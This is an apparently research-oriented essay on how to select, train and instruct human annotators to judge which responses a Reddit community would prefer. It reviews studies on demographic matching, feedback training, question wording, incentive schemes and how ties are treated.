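Demographic matching relies on the idea that someone who resembles a community's members will know what they like. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* measured how much resemblance helps people recognize a writer's emotions. The researchers collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each of their posts expressed. Six strangers then guessed the emotions in each post. Three of them shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

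The readers who matched the writer on three traits found an average of 39% of the writer's own emotions (a recall of 0.39), compared with 35% for the other readers. Their F1, which also penalises naming emotions the writer hadn't marked, was 0.30, compared with 0.28. Both differences were statistically significant but small. Five language models voting together did better than either group of readers. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race hardly helped either, and their median F1 stayed at 0.40.

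Many of the posts that readers misjudged most badly came from Reddit discussions, and the researchers suspect this was because readers couldn't see the rest of the conversation. A regular on the forum might have guessed what it was about, but a stranger of the same age, gender and race as the writer would have been no more likely to guess than any other stranger.

ComPO's filter for r/AskWomen, which admitted people who identified as women, is a good test of the assumption. In the data on offensive comments, agreement was 0.156 among women and 0.150 between women and everyone else, so being a woman barely predicted whether someone would share another woman's view of a comment. Pandita and colleagues also analysed a second dataset, of toxic comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, where the gap was wider but still not large, at 0.283 against 0.251. Gender may matter more on some r/AskWomen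 threads, because judging advice about books or relationships is different from judging offence. Even so, the filter can't separate women who know the forum from women who have never visited it.

Filtering annotators by politics has a related problem, because one trait can fit several forums. A conservative annotator would qualify for both r/Conservative and r/AskThe_Donald. He and colleagues compared the answers that GPT-4o had drawn from the two forums' comments and found a kappa of 0.59. That is much higher than the 0.01 between r/Conservative and r/Liberal, but the two right-leaning forums still differed on many questions. For example, when the question was the main worry about young people and marijuana, r/Conservative's answer was that it leads to harder drugs, and r/AskThe_Donald's was addiction. He and colleagues had told GPT-4o to write questions that would separate the forums, which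 exaggerates the differences. But pairwise comparisons for a particular forum are useful mainly where forums differ, and a shared ideology is least informative there. It is hard to think of any demographic trait that would help select annotators for r/AskHistorians.

Matching also gets harder as the number of traits grows. The emotion researchers' task was cheap, at $2.00 per reader for 8 to 10 minutes, but they still had trouble finding the right readers on Connect, the recruitment site they used. They tried to include non-binary and Hispanic participants but found too few, and they struggled to find Asian participants aged 44 to 59.

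The same study's method of collecting posts could be adapted to recruit real members. The researchers paid people $2.50 to upload screenshots of at least five things they had written on social media in the past year. Someone studying r/changemyview could ask for screenshots of comments made there, which would select people who had taken part in the forum rather than people who share a trait with its members. This would probably work for a forum with millions of members but not for one with a few thousand. It would leave out people who read and vote without commenting. It would also link a paid participant to a Reddit account, which may be acceptable for arguments about politics but would be a lot to ask of someone on r/EDAnonymous.

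## How are annotators taught what a community likes, and does it work?

Most studies have at least some annotators who don't know the forum. Researchers can deal with this in four ways: ask annotators to browse the forum, give them a written profile of it, make them pass a qualifying test, or let them practise on examples and then tell them the answers. A test mostly selects people instead of teaching them, and annotators who browse or read a profile have to judge for themselves whether they have understood. Only practice with feedback lets annotators find out when they are wrong.

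### Browsing

Kumar and colleagues had newcomers spend about ten minutes on the forum, watching the upvote counts as they read. Browsing conveys things that are hard to put into words, such as how long answers usually run, whether people swear and which jokes keep coming back. But popular comments appear at the top of the page, and comments removed by moderators are no longer visible. Annotators therefore see many successful comments and few unsuccessful ones, although they have to tell the two apart.

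In ten minutes, an annotator reading at an ordinary speed can also read only about 2,500 words, which may be just a handful of answers on r/AskHistorians. Two annotators who browse on different days will read different threads, and the researcher doesn't know what either of them learned.

### Reading a written profile

A community profile gives every annotator the same information, and researchers can publish it. Lin and Wei used profiles in the human study for their January 2026 benchmark. GPT-4o summarised each subreddit's identity and values from its 50 most upvoted posts. It also used the top 20 comments in a thread to describe how people there talk to one another.

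The compact version of a community's profile has six bullet points. Three cover who the members think they are, what they value and how warm and competent they seem. The other three cover style, the structure of conversations and the stances people take. Each point is limited to 15 words, so the whole profile has at most 90, and the prompts forbid quotations and examples. A longer version has four points in each half, each one or two sentences long. Lin and Wei don't say which version their annotators read.

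Suppose the profile of r/AskHistorians describes its members as valuing rigorous, well-sourced explanations. An annotator could use that to reject a pun, but not to choose between two long answers with footnotes. The description would fit r/history almost as well.

Lin and Wei recruited three annotators who were proficient in English and familiar with internet culture, and paid them about $15 an hour. All three judged every item, choosing the response that better matched the profile or calling a tie. Lin and Wei used these judgments to check a panel of three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Grok-4-Fast and Gemini-2.5-Flash). The panel's majority vote agreed with the human label on 97% of the comparisons labelled a win by people and 90% of those labelled a tie.

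Those figures are high, but Lin and Wei don't report how many comparisons went into them, how often the three annotators agreed, or how they combined the three labels into one. An accuracy of 90% on ten ties would be much weaker evidence than the same accuracy on a thousand.

The larger problem is that the annotators and the models used the same profile. Lin and Wei told annotators to judge solely by it, so anyone who knew the forum and thought the profile was wrong had to set that knowledge aside. If GPT-4o misdescribed a forum in the profile, the annotators and the LLM judges would make the same mistake, and their agreement would stay high. GPT-4o also competed in the benchmark and served as one of the judges, so the way it represents a community could affect the result at several stages.

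That picture may contain errors. A forum's 50 most upvoted posts are probably the ones that reached Reddit's front page, where outsiders vote on them. The summariser may also be biased. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise the comments that 15 subreddits voted up. They read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short, witty or casually profane comments as low effort or unprofessional, although the forums had liked them. A summariser with the same bias might well describe a forum as more earnest than it is. Researchers could check by asking members whether they recognise their forum in the profile, but Lin and Wei don't report doing so.

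Their own results suggest that summarising a community in a profile loses useful information. Models predicted a community's preferences better from raw threads than from the profile, and better from the profile than from basic information about the subreddit. With a profile, the best of the 17 models picked the community's favourite out of about four comments 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The annotators never took that test, so we don't know what they learned from the profile.

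As a rough analogy to teaching annotators, Goyal and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a highly upvoted comment above an ordinary one, where guessing would score 0.5. Adding the subreddit's name and description raised GPT-4o's score from 0.58 to 0.61 and two smaller models' scores by 0.01 each. Showing the models three labelled comments from the forum raised GPT-4o's score by 0.02 and didn't help the other two. A much smaller model trained on vote labels scored 0.65 without a description, and the best model overall scored 0.74.

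None of these is a current frontier model, and the results may not carry over to human annotators, who bring a sense of humour to the task but can't study thousands of labelled comments first. Still, a description seems to convey a little about what a forum likes, and a lot of practice seems to convey more.

Goyal and colleagues' best model scored 0.74 when they trained a separate copy for each of 15 forums, and 0.73 when they trained a single copy on all of them. Each separate copy had roughly a fifteenth of the data, so knowledge of the particular forum clearly helped. But most of what a model could learn from votes applied across all the forums. An annotator who learns what Reddit users like in general may already know most of what she can learn.

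### Passing a test

Qualifying tests are common when annotators report their own preferences. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early framework for studying how models learn from human feedback, five student authors labelled 25 pairs of model responses. They gave the same pairs to candidates and hired the 16 whose labels agreed most with their own. They then told these annotators to choose according to their own preference, even though they had hired them for agreeing with the five students.

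*HPSv3* (2025) describes a stricter test for people comparing AI-generated images. Twenty professional artists labelled 600 pairs, and each candidate had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random.

Both tests depend on who wrote the answer key. If researchers write the key for r/AskWomen, the test selects annotators who share the researchers' idea of r/AskWomen. Votes would avoid this, since the community supplies the answers, and Reddit has millions of pairs of real comments with scores attached. But votes are noisy, and a pass mark of 16 out of 20 would be far too high if good annotators predict them correctly only 60% or 70% of the time:

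| Annotator's true accuracy | Chance of scoring 16 or more out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |

A lower pass mark would let more people through, but the test would hardly distinguish between them. Someone with a true accuracy of 60% has a one in four chance of getting at least 14 of the 20 pairs right, and 14 is the average score for someone with 70% accuracy. A researcher would need about 180 pairs to tell those two people apart reliably. At a minute per pair, that would take three hours, which is more than most researchers ask of an annotator for the whole job. A 20-pair test with vote labels is therefore only useful for screening out people whose judgements are badly wrong, not for identifying the best judges.

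### Practising with feedback

In a calibration round, annotators label practice pairs and then compare their answers with a key or with one another. For example, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared long research reports, each starting with 20 practice pairs whose labels the authors had agreed on after extensive discussion. The practice was meant to get annotators to interpret four quality criteria the same way, without imposing a single correct taste.

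*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a group version, in which graduate students reviewed a set of chart-based insights together and discussed how they understood each criterion. According to the paper, this reduced ambiguity and improved agreement. It probably did, but three outsiders who discuss r/povertyfinance may only end up agreeing on a stereotype of the community.

Experiments comparing trained and untrained annotators are hard to find for preference labels, and there seem to be none for community judgements. One reason is that preference data often has no correct answers to score annotators against, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out. The paper also lists retraining as a common response to poor labels.

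*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compared two ways of giving annotators feedback over about a year. One group could question the researchers and get immediate replies, while the other received comments through an intermediary who decided how to pass them on. But the annotators were writing conversations instead of comparing responses. The two groups were also different populations, so any difference between them could have causes other than the feedback.

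The most useful experiment used a different task. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. They randomly assigned participants to learn the answer after every pair or only at the end. Over 17 scored pairs, the people who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair for the group with immediate feedback and didn't change significantly for the other group.

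Feedback also corrected people's confidence. Participants without it made the most mistakes when they felt surest, and at the highest level of confidence they did worse than chance. Milička and colleagues suspect that some were following a wrong rule, such as expecting AI text to be stiff, and had no way to find out. An annotator who is sure that r/AskMen dislikes long answers could also be wrong and, without feedback, have no way to find out.

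Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers gave people written advice, annotated examples or a labelled pair as training before asking them to detect AI text. All three groups improved, but only the gain from annotated examples was statistically significant. This adds a little support to the idea that practice teaches more than a written profile does.

The comparison is limited because every AI text in the experiment came from one model and probably had the same giveaways. Votes are also a less reliable answer key, so an annotator who picks the better comment and then learns it got only three upvotes may draw the wrong lesson.

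### Guessing the karma

The best direct evidence of how well people can predict a subreddit's votes comes from an online game, *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018). Players saw two images, with their titles, posted to the same subreddit. They said which one they preferred and guessed which had received more upvotes. After each pair, the game displayed the real scores for three seconds and showed whether the guess was correct.

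The 2,660 people who played in early 2017 made 20,674 judgements of 400 image pairs. The pairs came from eight image forums, including r/aww, r/funny and r/EarthPorn. Every pair contained at least one image from the top quarter of its forum by score, because early testers had complained that choosing between two unpopular images was too hard.

Players correctly guessed which image was more popular online 60.6% of the time. Glenski and colleagues describe this in their introduction as accuracy in predicting which image people preferred, but in their results they measured popularity by Reddit scores or by view counts on Imgur, which hosted many of the images. (The same image was more popular by both measures in 86% of pairs.) The players' own preferences matched the more popular image only 54.0% of the time. This suggests they could tell their own taste from Reddit's to some extent, which is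 encouraging for anyone who asks annotators to predict what a community likes.

Knowing the forum didn't seem to help. Players active on the subreddit were right 62.8% of the time, and non-users 63.5%. Given the margins of error, active members could have an advantage of up to about four percentage points. Glenski and colleagues also looked at 174 players who reported heavy use of Reddit on every question, and found no significant difference between them and people who never used the site. Correct answers also didn't take significantly longer than wrong ones.

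They then checked whether the votes matched what players themselves liked. The majority of players preferred the higher-scoring image in 68% of pairs. When one image was in the top 5% of its forum and the other in the bottom half, the figure rose to nearly 90%. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reanalyses the same data and concludes that the scores were a worse guide than a poll of three people to which image a person would prefer. This suggests using pairs with a very wide gap in votes for practice sets, because with narrower gaps the answer key will often contradict what most people like.

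The game provides only limited evidence about annotators who compare text. Glenski and colleagues deliberately chose forums where specialised knowledge didn't matter, so experience had little chance to help. People need no background to enjoy a picture of a puppy, but experience helps a regular on r/AskHistorians spot an answer that the moderators would delete. Many of the players also came from a forum about web games, and they judged images months or years after people had posted them.

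The players also had no training beforehand, but they got feedback as they played. A game lasted only ten pairs, and in the Czech experiment the feedback group had a clear lead only in the second half of its 20 trials. Glenski and colleagues don't report whether players improved over the ten pairs, but their data are public, so someone could check.

The figure is similar for text. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, collected pairs of tweets in which the same person linked to the same page in different words, usually within hours. They asked 106 people which tweet others would be more likely to retweet. The average person was right 61.3% of the time, although the researchers kept only pairs with a large difference in retweets. Participants were predicting what Twitter users in general would retweet, so the study doesn't show whether members of a community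 would do better.

Pooling the answers helped somewhat. Each pair had 39 judgements, and the majority was right for 73% of the pairs. If people had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right more than 90% of the time. Instead, they tended to be wrong about the same pairs, presumably because they shared the same mistaken ideas about what spreads, and adding more annotators would not correct those shared errors.

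### Screening for familiarity

Several studies rely on annotators to say how well they know a forum. *STEER-BENCH* (2025), a test of whether models can adopt the views of different subreddits, used four volunteers who knew Reddit well. For each topic, the volunteers said whether they were familiar with the subject and the two subreddits, and the researchers dropped the sections where annotators said they weren't. Someone who answered "maybe" counted half as much as someone who answered "yes".

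Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.712, about twice the average in ComPO. The volunteers had to match responses to one of two forums, and GPT-4o had written those responses to represent the forums' views. Matching them is probably much easier than predicting which of two plausible answers would get more upvotes, so it would be wrong to credit the screening for the high agreement.

GuessTheKarma gives researchers reason not to assume that people who say they know a forum will judge its preferences better. In the Czech experiment, people without feedback were poor at knowing when they were right, which is another reason to doubt self-reports. Screening by self-report also shrinks a pool of annotators that is already small for most forums. I expect familiarity to matter more on r/AskHistorians than on r/aww, but nobody has shown how much. For now, it makes more sense to record each annotator's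 familiarity and compare the groups afterwards than to turn newcomers away.

### A test that researchers could run

A fairly small experiment could test whether familiarisation works. A researcher could take pairs of real comments from the same thread, posted close together in time, with a wide gap in votes. Each annotator would guess which comment got more votes in 15 pairs, spend ten minutes browsing the forum with the source threads excluded, and then guess again on 15 new pairs.

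The number of judgements needed depends on the improvement the researcher wants to detect. For the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number before and again after is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the accuracy before browsing and p₂ is the accuracy after. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the part in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.21, or 0.45. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.01 gives 353 judgements before browsing and 353 after, so 24 annotators would be enough.

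| Accuracy before and after | Judgements needed each time | Annotators, at 15 pairs each time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | 1,467 | 98 |
| 60% and 70% | 353 | 24 |
| 60% and 75% | 149 | 10 |

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, so each annotator should get different pairs. If 24 people judged the same 15 pairs, the results would mostly reflect how hard those 15 are. One person's answers will still be somewhat correlated, so hiring a few more people than the table indicates would be wise.

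Annotators might also improve just from practice. A better design would randomly split them into two groups, with one browsing the target forum for ten minutes and the other browsing a different forum for the same time. It would need only the scores after browsing, with 353 judgements per group. If both groups did equally well, browsing would have taught them nothing specific to the target forum. With ComPO's estimate of a minute per comparison and pay of $15 an hour, 48 people would cost about $300 before fees. The researcher could also add a group that reads a profile and a group that practises on ten pairs with feedback, for another $150 per group.

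An improvement to 70% may be unrealistic, because it would bring a single annotator close to the 73% that a majority vote of 39 people reached in the study by Tan and colleagues. An improvement of five points seems more plausible, but detecting it takes about four times as many people.

When two responses are far apart in votes, often one is good and the other is useless, and anyone can tell which is which without knowing the forum. Researchers should therefore include some pairs where an LLM judge that isn't told the forum's name picks the response with fewer votes, since local knowledge is most likely to help there. Some of those vote results will be flukes, so researchers should score these pairs separately.

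Finally, some real members should take the same test. If they get 63% right, more browsing won't much help an outsider who gets 60%, but if they get 80%, she has a large gap to close with ten minutes of browsing.

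## What exactly should annotators be asked?

Even an annotator who knows a forum well can answer only the question she is given, and four of the research teams discussed so far each asked a different one. Kumar and colleagues asked which response would get more upvotes in a named subreddit. Lin and Wei asked which response better reflected the persona described in a community's profile. Gerard and Volkova had experts compare responses on relevance and authenticity. Zhang and colleagues asked both which answer in each pair looked more like a real platform user's and which one the annotator would prefer to like or endorse.

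### What each wording measures

Researchers can check answers to the upvote question, at least for real comments with known scores. But votes also depend on timing, and Kumar and colleagues didn't tell annotators what to assume about it. A clearer version would ask annotators to imagine both responses appearing in the thread at the same moment.

Lin and Wei gave their annotators three criteria: stance (expressing opinions or values consistent with the profile), tone and style (such as slang, formality and emotional intensity), and relevance (directly addressing the question). They didn't say which criterion should take priority when the criteria conflict. If one response fits the profile only in stance and the other only in tone and style, two annotators could agree about every criterion and still choose different responses.

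Lin and Wei asked their LLM judges a narrower question than their human annotators. They told the judges to consider only tone, style and communication habits, and to ignore how informative a response was unless the profile called for it. So although the judges and annotators agreed closely, they were answering different questions. They may have agreed because tone usually decided people's choices too, or because the response that fit the community better in tone rarely fit it worse in stance.

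A response can be authentic in Gerard and Volkova's sense, because it sounds like the community, without being welcome there. An insult may be authentic on a hostile forum even if most members wish people wouldn't post it. Gerard and Volkova warn against treating what a community accepts as what it endorses. Their method can reproduce harmful norms along with harmless ones, so this distinction matters a great deal on an eating-disorder forum.

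One of Kumar and colleagues' test questions for r/AskWomen shows how much annotators' answers can depend on how the question to them is worded. The poster asks whether it is ever okay for a man to look for a rich "sugar momma", and why there is such a stigma about it. Response A, from the baseline model, is "It's not ok. Because it's gross and dehumanizing." Response B, from ComPO, is a joke about a double standard in which a woman who does this is a gold digger but a man is a gentleman. All three annotators expected B to get more upvotes. The other rows of this table are guesses about how a sensible annotator might answer.

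| Question | Likely choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which will get more upvotes? | B | All three annotators chose it |
| Which fits the community's stance? | Unclear | A condemns the arrangement and B condemns unequal treatment, and members might agree with both |
| Which fits its tone? | B, if members like irony | The profile would have to mention this |
| Which is more relevant? | A | It answers the first question, while B denies the stigma that the poster asked about |
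| Which looks more human? | Unclear | Both are short and blunt |
| Which would you endorse? | Depends on the annotator | The question is about her own view |

### Does the wording change the labels?

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that it does, because the same people answered both questions about the same pairs. They recruited 100 university students who regularly used discussion platforms, and every student judged all 400 pairs. Each pair contained a real answer from Reddit, Quora or Zhihu and one from a language model.

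In 134 of the pairs, the model had written its answer without any example to imitate. The majority of students thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3% of these pairs, yet preferred the model's answer in 60.4%. The majority's two choices differed on 76 pairs, and the published percentages imply that in 74 of them, students thought the real answer looked more human but preferred the model's. Training a model on the labels for which answer looked more human would therefore push it away from its usual style, while training it on the preference labels would reinforce that style.

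Zhang and colleagues caution that both questions were on the same page, so answering one may have influenced the other. They had also told students to treat the two as separate judgements, which may have encouraged some to give different answers. Randomly assigning half the students to each question would have avoided both problems.

The students' preferences may not match the platforms' votes either. Among the real answers, explicit argument was weakly associated with lower engagement, and striking or memorable expression was associated with higher engagement. When Zhang and colleagues asked language models to write for high engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Students who preferred the models' answers may therefore have been responding to a quality that the platforms' users don't reward. Nobody on the platforms voted on the models' answers,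 so this can't be checked directly.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is further from the task because it studied sequential decisions, in which people compare two courses of action instead of two texts. It found that changing the interface, training people or rewording the question could shift their choices towards a chosen model of preference.

*AIR* (2025) compares instructions for a language model that labels responses in place of people. Models trained on the resulting labels averaged 42.7 over five benchmarks when the instruction was simply to score each response separately. Four instructions for comparing pairs, some with guidelines or a request for an explanation, gave averages between 40.7 and 41.9. The starting model scored 34.0, so training on the labels made much more difference than the choice of instruction. But these benchmarks test general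 ability, where most instructions favour the same kind of answer, while the communities a developer wants to tell apart may disagree about what a good answer is.

The wording of the question could have a large effect on annotators' answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of behavioural research to argue that people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and then construct one from cues in the task. People can also interpret the same question differently. An outsider judging for r/AskWomen is especially likely to rely on such cues and to read the question in her own way, since she has probably never considered what its members want.

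No published experiment seems to vary only the wording of a question about a community while keeping the responses and annotator pool the same. Such an experiment would be cheap to run because it would need no new models or votes.

### Asking for a preference or a prediction

Annotators can report what they prefer or predict what others would prefer. Glenski and colleagues point out that pollsters have the same choice between asking people whom they will vote for and asking who they think will win. David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers compared these two questions in *Forecasting Elections* (2011) and found that asking people who they think will win forecast winners better.

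Asking a voter who she expects to win gives a pollster more information than asking how she will vote, because her expectation also draws on what she has heard from friends, family and colleagues. Rothschild and Wolfers estimated that people answered the expectation question as if they had polled twenty of their friends. The question worked even with very unrepresentative samples, because a conservative surrounded by liberals can report that the liberals are ahead.

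The gain could be large for a subreddit. Suppose 60% of members prefer response A. A randomly chosen member who reports her own preference will pick A 60% of the time. If she has seen how 20 other members reacted and instead reports the majority view among the 21, she will pick A about 83% of the time.

Asking an annotator to predict the community's preference only works if she has seen how members react. A regular has read hundreds of threads along with their scores, but a newcomer has only ten minutes of browsing to go on. The polling research is therefore a good reason to ask members to predict, but a weaker reason to ask outsiders. The GuessTheKarma results are consistent with this, since players' predictions matched the votes only somewhat more often than their own preferences did. There is still one strong reason to ask an outsider to predict, which is that her own taste isn't evidence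 about the forum at all.

#### Paying people to agree

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) describes a way to elicit predictions about shared standards without the researchers knowing the right answer. Participants read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action is. They earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common rating among the other participants. Someone who privately thinks the norm is silly still has a reason to report it, because she expects everyone else to report it too.

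Krupka and Weber tested this with games in which one player divides money with another. People rated taking the other player's money as less appropriate than failing to share, even when both players ended up with the same amounts. Other people's behaviour in the games followed the same pattern, which suggests the ratings captured a real norm.

A researcher could ask members of r/AskHistorians to choose the response they think the forum prefers, and pay each member a bonus if most of the other participants chose the same one. The researcher wouldn't need forum votes, and the bonus would give members a reason to choose carefully.

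The main objection is that participants want to match one another, and they could match on things other than the norm. Glenski and colleagues explain that someone who notices a detail others will probably miss has a reason to ignore it. For example, a medieval historian might see that a polished response cites a book that doesn't exist. If she expects most other participants to choose that response anyway, she expects to lose the bonus by rejecting it, so the payment discourages her from using the knowledge the researcher recruited her for.

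Outsiders who are paid for matching each other have even less knowledge of the community to draw on. Three people who have never read r/povertyfinance can still match by choosing what everybody assumes poor people like. They would probably earn their bonuses, and the researcher would see high agreement. Paying outsiders for matching the choices of actual members, or the votes on real comments, would remove the incentive to rely on this stereotype.

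However, the obvious answer can be right if most voters on a thread also miss the invented book, because the polished response will then get more upvotes. Whether the historian's knowledge belongs in the label depends on whether the researcher wants to predict votes or to learn what members would choose if they had all the facts.

#### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring rule that doesn't favour the obvious answer, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. In its simplest form, her score is:

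score = ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here k is the answer she gave, x_k is the share of respondents who gave it, and y_k is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted for it. In the second part, p_j is her prediction for answer j, and the sum runs over all the answers. This part is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

Suppose 40% of members prefer response A, but everyone predicted that only 25% would. Members who chose A get ln(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47, from the first part. Members who chose B get ln(0.60 / 0.75), or −0.22. All of them also lose 0.05 for their inaccurate predictions. The minority does better because its answer was more common than people expected.

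This encourages honesty because people treat their own taste as evidence about other people's. A member who likes A will usually estimate A's popularity to be higher than members who like B do. She therefore thinks A is the answer most likely to be more common than predicted, so she expects to score best by saying she likes it. Prelec proved that honesty is her best strategy if everyone else is honest, there are many respondents, and they all start from the same background beliefs.

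Glenski and colleagues cite a comparison in which product ratings collected this way converged on those from an ordinary survey, but faster and with far less variance. They didn't use the method in their own game because they had no way to collect ratings from peers.

The method suits a large panel of members better than three hired annotators. With three people, the share who chose A can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, and the logarithm is undefined if someone predicts 0% for an answer that others give. The method also assumes that respondents' own preferences are evidence of the group's, and an outsider's are not. But a researcher can ask members the two questions without using the scoring, and learn both what they want and how well they know one another's preferences.

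### The most typical member

Kumar and colleagues' advice to imagine the community's most typical member is easy to follow and probably helps people set aside their own taste, but it has two problems.

The typical member's favourite response may not get the most upvotes. In a thread with 100 readers, suppose 70 slightly prefer response A, but only one in ten of them upvotes it. The other 30 love response B, and half of them upvote it. B wins by 15 votes to 7, even though the typical reader prefers A. The people who open a thread may also differ from the typical member. A question on r/AskWomen about menopause will attract readers who are older than the forum's average, and their votes will determine which answer ranks highest.

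The other problem is that minority views disappear. If a forum splits 60 to 40 over whether people in debt should ever spend money on holidays, three annotators who correctly imagine its typical member will all side with the 60% every time the subject comes up. None of their labels will reflect the minority's view, and their perfect agreement will make the forum look united when it isn't. If the researcher instead asked randomly chosen members what they preferred, about 40% of the individual labels would reflect the minority's view.

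Kumar and colleagues warn that models tuned to a community's norms could reinforce stereotypes and alienate people who differ from the majority. They suggest several remedies for deployed systems, but changing the advice to annotators would deal with part of the problem earlier.

The simplest change is to ask annotators how many out of 100 regular members would prefer A after reading both responses. If three annotators answer 55, 60 and 80, the average is 65, whereas a majority label would record only that A wins. Annotators can also report that a forum is divided without pretending to know which side is ahead.

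Estimating percentages is probably harder than choosing a favourite. Lin and Wei asked 17 models either to pick a community's favourite comment or to divide 100% among the candidates. All 17 identified the favourite less often when they had to give percentages. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, and GPT-4o's from 39% to 32%.

Their results also show that a percentage question can reward cautious answers. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the real distributions overall, but the comment it ranked highest was the favourite less than 10% of the time. It may mostly have given near-even splits, which are never very far from the truth but give little information about what the community likes. An annotator who always answers 50 would do the same. Asking her to choose a response first and then estimate the percentage would make this less likely.

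People may also find it hard to tell 60% from 65%. Five bands, from "almost everyone would prefer A" to "almost everyone would prefer B", would be easier to use and would still distinguish a divided forum from a united one.

### Rules that decide what counts as good

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of instructions. Descriptive instructions encourage annotators to report their own beliefs, so that the data captures the range of opinion. Prescriptive instructions ask them to apply one standard that the researcher chose. When Röttger and colleagues had different groups label the same tweets for hate speech, annotators with detailed prescriptive guidelines agreed with each other far more than those reporting personal opinions. The higher agreement came from the shared rules and didn't mean that the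 annotators shared a view of hate speech.

Asking annotators what a community would prefer fits neither category neatly. The annotator has to set her own opinion aside, as she would under prescriptive instructions, but the standard comes from the community, and the researcher usually doesn't know what it is. If the researcher adds rules about quality, part of the standard comes from the researcher.

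Annotators sometimes act on behalf of a system's designers, applying the designers' preferences at scale. Coyne calls this the extension model. His main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers. They wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject candidate annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. These practices make sense when the designers' judgement is the standard, but they would be a mistake in a study of what r/AskWomen prefers.

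ComPO's guideline combines the two approaches. The community is supposed to set the standard, but the researchers set the rules that factual errors are minor and self-contradiction is serious. Together, these rules favour confident, consistent responses, even though they may be wrong.

Suppose someone in a finance forum has $3,000 of credit card debt at 24% interest and asks whether to pay it off or build up savings. Response A recommends saving first because the debt costs only about $60 a year. That is actually the monthly cost. The annual cost is about $720, and A's whole argument depends on the mistake. Response B gives the right figure and recommends paying off the card, but then suggests keeping $500 back for emergencies. A hurried annotator might think B contradicts itself. Under the guideline, she would then penalise B heavily and A only slightly, although B is much better advice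 and members of r/personalfinance would probably spot A's error within minutes.

On r/AskHistorians, the same rules would penalise careful answers. A good response to the question about medieval snails would present several explanations, give the evidence against each and perhaps conclude that nobody knows. That can look inconsistent beside a response that confidently gives one explanation and invents a source for it. The guideline treats the invented source as a minor error, but the forum can remove an answer for it.

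Annotators didn't need a separate rule about errors, because the instruction to follow the community already covered how to treat them. Annotators should be free to overlook or penalize errors as the forum's members would.

A researcher who also wants to know about accuracy can ask about it separately, as Kumar and colleagues did with a box for gibberish. Another box for factual errors would have kept the researchers' own standard of accuracy out of the label for what the community prefers. The researchers could then have decided whether to train a model on a popular answer that is wrong.

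### A wording to start from

For a forum like r/AskHistorians, a researcher could begin by asking, "Imagine that both responses appeared in this thread at the same time. Which one would more of the forum's regular members prefer?" The annotator would then use the five bands to estimate how many out of 100 regulars would agree with her choice. A researcher who wants to predict votes could replace "regular members" with "people who vote on the thread," but the question should name one group or the other.

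Annotators should also say which response they prefer themselves. Members' answers are direct evidence about the community, while outsiders' answers help check whether they are predicting the forum's preferences or reporting their own. If an outsider's own preference matches her prediction on 29 pairs out of 30, she may share the forum's taste, but she is more likely reporting her own taste both times. Since one answer can influence the other, the researcher could put the personal question on a separate page after the predictions, or ask it only for a subset of pairs.

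## What should annotators do when neither response is better?

Even when the question is clearly worded, annotators won't always be able to pick the better response. An annotator judging for r/povertyfinance may read two responses about debt twice and still not know which one the forum would prefer. Most studies either let her mark a tie or require her to choose one. The drawbacks of each option depend on why she can't decide.

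### What a tie can mean

She could have any of four reasons for seeing no winner:

| Reason | Example on r/povertyfinance | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses are equally good | Both explain how to ask a hospital to reduce a bill | Let the model write either |
| Both are equally bad | Both tell someone with no savings to buy shares | Get better responses and compare those |
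| She can't tell | Both use terms she doesn't know | Ask another annotator |
| The community is split | One defends taking a holiday while in debt and the other condemns it | Record the split |

The most important case here is a split community, which hardly comes up when annotators report their own taste. An annotator who believes that r/povertyfinance is evenly divided over holidays is making a definite claim about the forum, and she may be surer of it than of most winners she picks. But if there is only one tie button, her label looks the same as one from a newcomer who didn't understand either response.

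If members don't mind which response they get, a developer can safely use either one, but if they are divided, either one will annoy about half of them. A developer who discards every tie also discards the questions on which members disagree most, so the remaining data makes the forum look more united than it is.

The ComPO guideline (Kumar et al.) defines a tie as two responses that are equally likely to receive upvotes. This includes pairs where both responses are good, pairs where both are bad, and pairs that would split the forum. Annotators who couldn't tell which response the forum would prefer also had to mark a tie, because they had no other option. The boxes for marking gibberish identify some of the bad pairs, but not those where both responses are fluent and the forum would hate them.

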